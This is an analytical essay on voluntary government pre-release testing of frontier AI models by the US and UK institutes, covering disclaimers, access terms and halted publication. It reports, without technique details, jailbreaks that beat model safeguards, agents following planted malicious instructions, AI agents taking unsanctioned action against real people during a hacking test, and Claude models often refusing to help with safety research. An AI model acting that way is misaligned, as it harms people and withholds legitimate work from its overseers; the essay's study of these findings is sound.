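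The o1 report says its results should not be taken as an indication of whether any system, or any part of one, is "safe or appropriate for release". This makes more sense as a refusal to give a verdict than as a literal claim, which would be too strong. The same words appear in the Sonnet report, where both institutes had just found that one part of the system, its safeguards, failed under attack, which is some indication about safety. The institutes also wrote that measuring capabilities can inform strategies against misuse, so they can't have thought their work had no bearing on safety. Because they gave no verdict, neither OpenAI nor a critic could cite the o1 report as official proof that o1 was or wasn't fit for release.

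The institutes next call the findings preliminary and the assessment partial. The assessment covered a specific set of domains at one point in time, with methods that were still changing. They add that judging how large and how likely the risks are would require considering factors they had not examined. They don't list those factors there, but elsewhere in the report they say they would need to see how criminals misuse models in practice and run laboratory studies of whether a model helps people carry out biological work.

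The strangest disclaimer concerns comparisons between models, which the institutes wrote were there only to help with scientific interpretation and "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Yet the comparisons are the main result. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the web summary of the o1 test, leads with the finding that o1 largely performed on par with the reference models. A 45% score on Cybench is hard to interpret without a comparison. The institutes had good reasons for the warning, since their agents suited some models better than others and they mostly did not control for cost. But a reader who took it at face value would have to disregard the institutes' own leading finding.

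The word "endorsement" appears only at the end of the report, in two disclaimers. The first is that the comparisons do not endorse any system's capabilities or its suitability for a task. The second is that naming a commercial product or vendor does not imply that NIST or the British department recommends or endorses it. This second disclaimer follows a remark about the "products and equipment" used in the tests, and it reads like standard wording from an agency that often has to name the brand of an instrument. It is broad enough to cover OpenAI and Anthropic too, but it doesn't address approval that people infer from the test itself rather than from a company being named in the report.

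The Sonnet disclaimer's clauses on release, comparisons and endorsement are almost identical to those in the o1 disclaimer. It describes the domains as "narrow" where the o1 version has "specific", and it mentions safeguards because the institutes tested them. Only the o1 report has a separate note about missing mitigations and faulty tool use, which makes it more candid about how the model tested differed from the model sold.

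Few people read technical reports of 30 or 40 pages, and the short web summaries that the institutes also published leave out the two most important disclaimers. Neither the o1 summary nor US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* contains the sentence about a system being safe or appropriate for release, or the one about endorsement. Both state that the findings are preliminary and that time and resources were limited, and the Sonnet summary adds that the safeguard results cannot determine the model's risks on their own. But both conclusions call the institutes' work "independent safety assessments", although the full o1 report described it as limited to measuring capabilities.

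### What a reader could properly conclude

A reader of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report could conclude that the model hacked at roughly a beginner's level, perhaps slightly better than its predecessor, and that its safeguards were about as easy to get past as those of other models on the market. The institutes didn't use these findings to argue for release. Someone else could argue that weak safeguards matter less when a model can't do much harm, and that competing models were no better protected. That might be right, but the reports don't contain enough evidence to complete the argument. Among other gaps, the UK biology results are missing, and the American tests covered practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons.

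The o1 report suggests that the build the institutes tested, briefly and with a simple agent, did about as well as existing models on most tasks and better on cryptography challenges. The institutes didn't test the model's safeguards, so the report doesn't support any conclusion about them. OpenAI published its own tests of resistance to jailbreaks in the system card, but neither government checked those results in this report.

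The successes in these reports are better evidence than the failures. Solving a cryptography challenge showed that o1 could do it, unless the answer had leaked, while failing one showed only that this build, with this agent, did not solve it within ten attempts of 100 messages each. Almost every limitation the institutes listed makes the models look weaker than they were. An alarming score would therefore have deserved more trust than a reassuring one, and most of the capability scores were reassuring.

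The Sonnet test also bears on the charge that a bad result would neither stop a launch nor change what the public hears. Anthropic launched the model with safeguards that both institutes had got past. The institutes did not record in either report what Anthropic or OpenAI changed in response to the findings, if anything. But they published the bad result plainly and under their own names, which is hard to reconcile with a process designed to flatter the companies. By 19 November, anyone who looked could learn that an official test was no sign of strong safeguards.

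The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model's release, too late for anyone who chose the model in October. The institutes had published no scores or disclaimer for either model when it launched.

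## What voluntary access lets the institutes test

The institutes had limited time with o1 and tested an unfinished build, and no law entitled them to more. Under voluntary access, the developer determines much of what a government test can find. It chooses whether to submit a model at all, which version to send, when to send it, how long testing can last, which safeguards are in place and how much background information to share. It also has some say over publication, because access usually comes with confidentiality terms.

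### What the developer decides

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices into depth of access, information and time.

With "black-box" access, the shallowest kind given before release, testers send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would, though the developer may also let them see the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may let testers retrain the model on their own data. "White-box" access lets them examine and alter everything that happens inside the network. Companies often give outside testers only black-box access. Testers who can only send requests may miss a dangerous ability because they never find the request that triggers it, and retraining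 the model is one way to bring such an ability out.

A model's refusal to explain how to break into a network doesn't show whether it could. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask for a version that refuses less, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The results then apply to a model that no customer will use. To find out how well the safeguards work, the center would also need the version with its safeguards intact.

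Developers also have information that would help testers interpret test results, such as what the training data covered and what the company's own tests found, but they may share very little of it. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful to know but much less informative than the results themselves.

Time is the easiest of these to compare. The UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed.

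Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Retraining a model or probing its safety filters gives testers knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked, and a competitor could work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words. A long test can also delay a launch, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the institute reports on a version that was never released. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks with contracts, controlled connections and testing on company premises, though they concede that some of the privacy tools they favour are still too slow or cumbersome to use at scale.

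As with the joint reports, errors in a short or shallow test mostly make a model look safer than it is. But a developer can call its model "tested" whether an institute spent five days asking it questions or a month with full access, and a customer who sees only that word can't tell which happened.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The public can see only part of how the American agreements settle some of these choices. According to NIST, the memoranda of understanding that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 provided for access to major new models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding. The center could have complained but not sued if either company had stopped sending models.

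When the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda but did not explain what had changed.

NIST disclosed more this time about how the testing works. In addition to tests of models with safeguards removed, the new agreements allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies. The center had also tested state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, which counts in its favour because a company can't use a test to promote a launch that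 hasn't happened. Those evaluations could inform officials without lending credibility to a product.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route to early access. Its third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

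The classified benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means how good a model is at hacking. It does not cover biology or other ways a model might cause harm. The NSA's director decides which models become "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. NIST has only a consulting role in this section of the order, through the Commerce Secretary.

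A model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" by being unusually capable of attacking computer systems, so the designation is closer to a hazard label. It involves no finding about whether the developer's safeguards are any good, though a customer could easily take it for a mark of quality.

The voluntary part of the American order is a framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with them to choose those partners. The general public may have to wait longer. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the American maximum is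 about the minimum considered adequate for most evaluations under the European code.

The window exists mainly to give defenders a head start. Under the order, the trusted partners are expected to help protect critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the deadlines for the order's other tasks, most of which involve securing government computers and finding and patching software flaws. Officials could do all of this work well without forming an opinion on whether a model should go on sale.

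The section ends with the clause against mandatory licensing, which restricts only what officials may base on that section. The clause leaves Congress free to pass a licensing law and officials free to ask a company to limit a model's release. Officials asked OpenAI to do so with GPT-5.6 about three weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

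The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the testing metrics and start date were also secret. Officials met technology companies the next day, but it was still unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

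By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and no public text seems to have appeared since.

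| Arrangement | Terms that are public | Terms that officials left out of their announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda of August 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research; feedback on safety improvements | What counts as a major model; length of access; whether safeguards are on or off; who approves publication |
| Agreements of May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join) | Tests before and after release; frequent use of models with reduced or removed safeguards; classified testing; evaluators from several agencies | Length of access; what changed for Anthropic and OpenAI; who approves publication |
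| Framework under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' access; a classified hacking benchmark; the NSA director decides which models count | The document itself; the metrics and threshold; the start date |

In all three cases the public knows roughly what the government may look at and almost nothing about when it may speak.

### Models the UK institute did not get

The British government doesn't tell the public which models its institute has received. In January 2026 a parliamentarian pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions, includes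 the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who wants to know which models the institute didn't receive has to rely on companies and journalists, and the resulting list is probably incomplete.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case. Google released it on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models, but did not answer when asked whether either government had received this one, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google published its first safety document for the model 22 days after the release. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

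At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to explain whether and how outside bodies, such as government institutes, took part in its testing. Asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, as Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians sent an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google said only then that the institute had tested the model. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, "as part of our development process", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But it also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

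Someone who read only the first half of that answer would assume that British officials had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it. Google would presumably argue that the March version was "experimental", as a senior director called it in April, so a later test still came before the real launch. That is hard to accept when so many people could already use the product. The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public for feedback on whether the brakes work.

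The other well-documented case is Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model Anthropic withheld from general release in the spring of 2026. Anthropic released it that September without first giving it to the UK institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

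### The White House request

The reason for that arrangement became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

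The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Under the June order, the government also sees a model first and trusted partners get it afterwards. But developers choose whether to take part, and the order does not mention foreign governments. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it deals with allies.

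Press accounts differed on whose decision it was to withhold the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described Anthropic as having declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, while Politico's reporting suggested that the company was going along with Washington. Both could be accurate, since a company can withhold a model to comply with an official request. But they would give a British customer quite different impressions of Anthropic, and the company did not clarify whose decision it was.

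On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, so American developers could again give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". Neither the White House nor the two companies had responded when Reuters relayed the story (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph's report described what companies were now allowed to do, and it remains unclear whether Anthropic went on to submit Mythos 5.1.

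Before September 2026, the usual worry about voluntary testing was that a company might refuse. That month the American government interfered with the British institute's access, and the institute, which Bloomberg has described as the best-funded of its kind, could do little about it. Its access turned out to depend on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of American companies.

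### What a missing test tells a buyer

When submission is optional, the word "tested" mainly shows that a developer cooperated with a government, and it matters which one. In late September, a company that gave the UK institute a new model before the US had tested it would have been disregarding a request from the US government.

A lack of testing is harder to interpret. The developer may have refused, or it may have been in a hurry, as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it wrote that it wanted in more people's hands "asap". Politics may have interfered, as it apparently did with Mythos 5.1, or the testers may have been busy. Only a refusal reveals much about the developer, and none of these explanations reveals much about the model.

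The invented batch of a thousand models from earlier shows what this does to a buyer's reasoning. There, 45 acceptable and 10 unacceptable models lacked the "tested" label, so its absence lowered a buyer's confidence from 90% to about 82%. Now suppose that politics or a tight schedule also prevents the test for one in five of the remaining models, good and bad alike. This adds 171 acceptable and 18 unacceptable models to the untested group, and the chance that an untested model is acceptable becomes

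(45 + 171) / (45 + 171 + 10 + 18) = 216 / 244 ≈ 0.885.

A missing test now lowers confidence in a developer's model by 1.5 percentage points instead of eight. Confidence in a tested model is still 90.5%, because the disruption removed the same share of good and bad models from testing.

This weakens Ball and Frazier's argument that companies will take part to protect their reputations. Refusing a test hurts a company's reputation only if people can tell that it refused. When a missing test could have several innocent explanations, and the government won't say which models it has received, a company that doesn't want the scrutiny can appear to have run out of time. The episode in September gave American developers a particularly good excuse, whether or not any of them wanted to avoid testing.

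### The case for taking what companies offer

Defenders of voluntary access have a strong case that it gave the institutes access to models that no law in either country entitled them to see. While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became the responsible minister, but in February 2025 the press reported that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In the United States, the June order ruled out using its testing provisions as a basis for licensing. For most of this period, the realistic alternative to testing by invitation was no government testing of unreleased models.

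Voluntary access also let the US center test unreleased models and models with their safeguards removed. A company forced to submit to testing might have supplied only the minimum the law required. A British law would not necessarily have helped with Mythos 5.1 either, because Parliament can set conditions on products sold in Britain, and Anthropic was offering that model only to organisations in the United States.

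Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better case for legislation. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Google had released the model to a very large number of people, so a legal duty to submit it before release would have met none of the obstacles that arose over Mythos. Joseph Miller, who runs the campaign group PauseAI UK, drew that conclusion at the time, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

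## Who tells the public what the tests found

A journalist had to ask to establish that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, because neither institute had published anything that confirmed it.

The public can learn about a government test from the institute, the developer, or officials and the press. In 2024 the institutes reported on their tests themselves, with disclaimers, but only after the models had launched. The three accounts have since diverged, and a customer's idea of a tested model depends a good deal on which one they hear.

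### After the o1 report

The o1 report of December 2024 appears to be the last that the two institutes published together on an American model. Since then, NIST's list of the US center's output has included guidelines, workshop findings, research posts and assessments of Chinese models, but no report devoted to an American one. Yet the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

The institutes published together again on 23 July 2026, but about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their assessment came out a week after the model, a shorter gap than for either of the 2024 reports.

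The UK's AI Security Institute has carried on alone and names the American models it tests. It has reported on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and wrote that the first two showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It also disclosed in an incident report that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test, which suggests that looking good is not its main concern.

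So an American who wants an official account of an American model will usually have to read a British one.

### Four launches side by side

| Launch | What the developer told the public | What the institutes published | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Unnamed outside testers; in August, that the UK institute had tested it | Nothing at launch | The institute received the model only after the public did |
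| ChatGPT's agent features (OpenAI, 2025) | That the US center's work had brought two new vulnerabilities to light | No report on NIST's list | How serious the center thought they were |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | A section on each institute's hacking tests | A UK report; from the US center, scores in a report on a Chinese model | Whether the final safeguards worked |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | That only certain American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government on wider access | Nothing at launch | What American testers found, if they tested it |

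The fullest record is for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card has a section on each institute's hacking tests, and the two sections together run to about a page. The center published no report on the model, so OpenAI is the main public source for what American officials found.

The British testers also published their findings. They found what they called a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it took them six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the institute cautioned that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders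 and alarms of real ones.

Anyone who read the British report knew that the safeguards had failed under expert attack and that no official had been able to confirm the repair. Someone who heard only that two governments had tested GPT-5.5 would have missed these facts, the two most useful ones about the test. The released version also clearly differed from the tested one in its safeguards, the part that had failed.

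OpenAI itself disclosed the problem with ChatGPT's agent features. CyberScoop reported on a blog post in which the company described its work with both institutes and said that its work with NIST had yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a company that reports on tests of its own product chooses the wording and timing, and it has much less reason to describe an unfixed flaw than a fixed one. Nothing obliges it to repeat an institute's disclaimers, either.

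Findings about sabotage, in which a model deliberately does bad work or undermines its overseers, can take months to come out. The UK institute's researchers tested four models, including a preview build of Claude Opus 4.5, for signs that they would sabotage research on AI safety. The paper appeared in April 2026, more than four months after Opus 4.5 went on sale. Nexairi Mentis, which summarised the paper, reports that none of the four models was confirmed to have committed sabotage, but that two Claude models often refused to help with the research at all. A company could accurately quote the first finding alone, and its customers would not know how often the models had refused.

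OpenAI also gave the UK institute two sections in its system card for GPT-5.6. One covers alignment, roughly whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the other covers monitorability, how easily overseers can catch it misbehaving. Findings on these topics are harder for an outsider to interpret than a hacking score, so readers depend more on whoever explains them.

Some developers describe the testing arrangements in terms that come close to implying government endorsement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced partnerships with both institutes and said that combining their expertise with Microsoft's would help manage risks in ways that "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Microsoft presented trust in the technology as a benefit of the partnerships before the public had seen any results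 from them, though it did not claim that any particular model had passed a test.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

The official remark that sounded most like approval came from outside both institutes. On 6 May 2026, the day after the US center announced its new testing agreements, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Goldman's Fortune article *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

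The quotation is genuine, but the sentence began with "We're studying possibly an executive order". Without that opening, the quotation seems to describe the tests already under way.

Hassett retreated five days later, telling CNBC that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). The June order ruled out mandatory licensing, so the drug comparison never became policy. But in the same interview, Hassett said officials were working with companies to make sure that models wouldn't cause extreme harm before the public got them. Someone who watched both interviews could easily have concluded that the government was checking each model for safety by some lighter method.

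Goldman also quoted Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the software-security group OWASP. Van der Veer supported vetting models but warned against assuming that it makes the systems companies build with them secure. His warning applies to most official statements about testing, because the testers examined a model rather than the products that customers buy.

British ministers have talked about results differently, at least in the case of Mythos Preview. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that other countries had taken an interest in the institute after it showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall was promoting the institute, and because the finding was a warning, her remark did little to promote Anthropic's model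 beyond confirming that it was powerful.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on models while the government put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retold the story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A month earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation the section of its website about the new testing agreements.

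Officials gave no clear public reason. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That may well have been the motive, but Gizmodo wrote only that the instruction came "amid" the concern. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why one part of the government should stop publishing.

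Rivalry between agencies is another possible explanation. The June order gave the Treasury and the security agencies a role in testing, and some officials thought the center was already doing that work. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether officials ordered a pause because they feared attackers or because they wanted to sideline a competing office. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before.

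The first question from Congress came within three weeks, when Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the June order and had no complaint about the NSA's role. The only publications he singled out for praise were about Chinese models.

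Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking the center's assessment reports, removing the documents about testing agreements and ousting two of its directors, and wanted answers by 1 September. Most of the letter, however, was about Khanna's worry that the center had no permanent head and no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

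By November the Associated Press was reporting, in the story ABC News carried, that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too strong if taken literally. The center released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. After its latest change of name, it also published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things, with comments open until February 2027.

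The June instruction hardly changed the public record on American models, because nearly eighteen months had already passed without a report on one. It did make the lack of reports a decision, where before it might have been due to slowness or caution. It also ended the possibility that a bad enough result would lead the center to publish its findings.

### What the center publishes about Chinese models

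In the year starting in September 2025, the center published at least six assessments of Chinese models. The first covered three models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

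These differences are large, and a buyer would want to know about them. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further in the same press release, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was using a report from the institute that tests these products to tell customers which country's products to buy. This is the closest either institute has come to an open endorsement, and it covered a whole national industry.

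Later assessments were drier in tone. A November 2025 evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a public audit that compares the developer's claims with results the center got by running the model on its own servers. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center measured it as well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that it wrote itself and kept from leaking into training data. The center has not published a check like this on any American developer's system card since the halt, or in the year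 before it.

American models do appear in the assessment, as the yardstick. The hacking results, as percentages, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive: 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

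The center ran these tests on American models with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are the filters and blocks that a developer puts around a model. The refusals trained into the models stayed on. The center said plainly in its appendix that the public versions have the system-level safeguards on.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses American models in the same way. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5 in the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos had completed in the spring. The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

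The GLM-5.2 assessment does lack a section on propaganda. It covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. In 2025 the center had reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Khanna had a point, particularly because, in its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to do that research and, "as appropriate", publish it.

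### What readers can take from the silence

If the center never publishes on American models, its silence about any one of them carries no information, and the buyer from the worked example, who was 90.5% confident in a tested model, should still be 90.5% confident. But the center often publishes detailed assessments of Chinese models, without warning readers that it doesn't do this for American ones. A reader who has seen it list DeepSeek's faults might reasonably but wrongly expect it to do the same for an American company, and so take the lack of a report on GPT-5.5 as a sign that the center found little wrong.

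The reports on Chinese models also show American ones in a favourable light. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the center tried about 30 publicly known jailbreaks against each model, using GPT-5.5 with the safeguards the public gets. The American models it tested answered far fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. That finding is true and relevant, but the British testers had written their own jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards and beaten all of them in an afternoon. Resisting publicly known jailbreaks is a separate ability from resisting a determined expert, and American readers heard from their own government only about the first.

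Competitors can also use these assessments. Twelve days after the center's report on GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quoted it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, which sells a rival model. They added their own finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The post makes clear who ran which tests, but quoting a government report about another company's product still makes Claude look better.

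The center may publish less about American models because it owes confidentiality to the American companies it has agreements with and not to Z.ai. That innocent explanation doesn't account for why its reports cover only adversaries' systems, when its mandate, as NIST states it, covers evaluations of "U.S. and adversary" systems.

### The case for keeping results back

There are serious arguments for keeping test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network, or of the wording that got past its safeguards, would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Even without those details, attackers who learned that a product's safeguards were weak would know where to start. Companies also give testers unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and might share less if they expected the results to be made public.

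But the institutes' own conduct suggests that these arguments justify withholding methods more than results. The UK institute disclosed that GPT-5.5's safeguards had failed without publishing the jailbreak. Five weeks after the reported halt, the US center published hacking scores for three American models in a document about another developer's model. If it is safe to publish Mythos Preview's score there for comparison, it is hard to see why publishing it in a report on Mythos Preview would be dangerous. The companies may have agreed only to the first use, but outsiders can't tell because the publication terms are not public.

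There is also some evidence that bad publicity does not drive companies away. After the UK institute published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI worked with it again on GPT-5.6. The institute then published another unflattering report, on GPT-6 Astra. That is one company, and it may mind a British report less than an American one, but its behaviour is the opposite of what the confidentiality argument predicts.

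Neither argument applies easily to the rules of the process. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project about documents on its voluntary testing framework. It then declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had complained in July that officials had evaluated models, held them back and then allowed their release while nobody outside knew what would make a model safe enough. In August, when the White House did not publish the finished framework, the Cato Institute (2026) concluded in another post that everyone else would have to take the word of the White House and the companies. A developer might tune a model to land just under a published threshold, which is a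 reason to keep the threshold secret but a poor reason to hide who does the testing and what happens to a model that exceeds it.

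## How people read official tests, marks and disclaimers

No published study appears to have measured what people conclude when they hear that the UK institute or the US center tested a model. An experiment could show some people a launch announcement that mentions the test and others one that doesn't, then ask both groups whether the government has approved the model. The evidence for the second premise of the charge, that audiences read the news as approval, is therefore indirect. It comes from opinion polls, experiments with labels on imaginary AI products, and long American experience with dietary supplements, drugs and shares.

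### What polls show about government testing

The closest poll is *AI Toplines* (2026) by AIPI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy. Eight days after President Trump signed the June order, pollsters told 1,007 likely voters that government experts were testing advanced models for national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, before release. After reading an argument on each side, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. When asked which they preferred, 65% wanted the government to require reviews and 22% wanted them to stay voluntary.

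These answers count against the idea that voluntary testing falsely reassures the public that oversight is adequate. But the pollsters had just explained what "voluntary" meant, and headlines rarely include that explanation. Their question also called the tests "government safety testing", although the introduction had described something narrower, and a casual reader could easily make the same mistake.

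In US surveys, people tend to favour independent experts over government to test or govern AI, and government over companies. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% of US adults said independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. The governance group Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government. In a survey of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, national regulators ranked above AI companies among the bodies that should determine how advanced AI develops. A government's name could therefore add some credibility to a company's own assurances, though less than a respected scientific body's name would.

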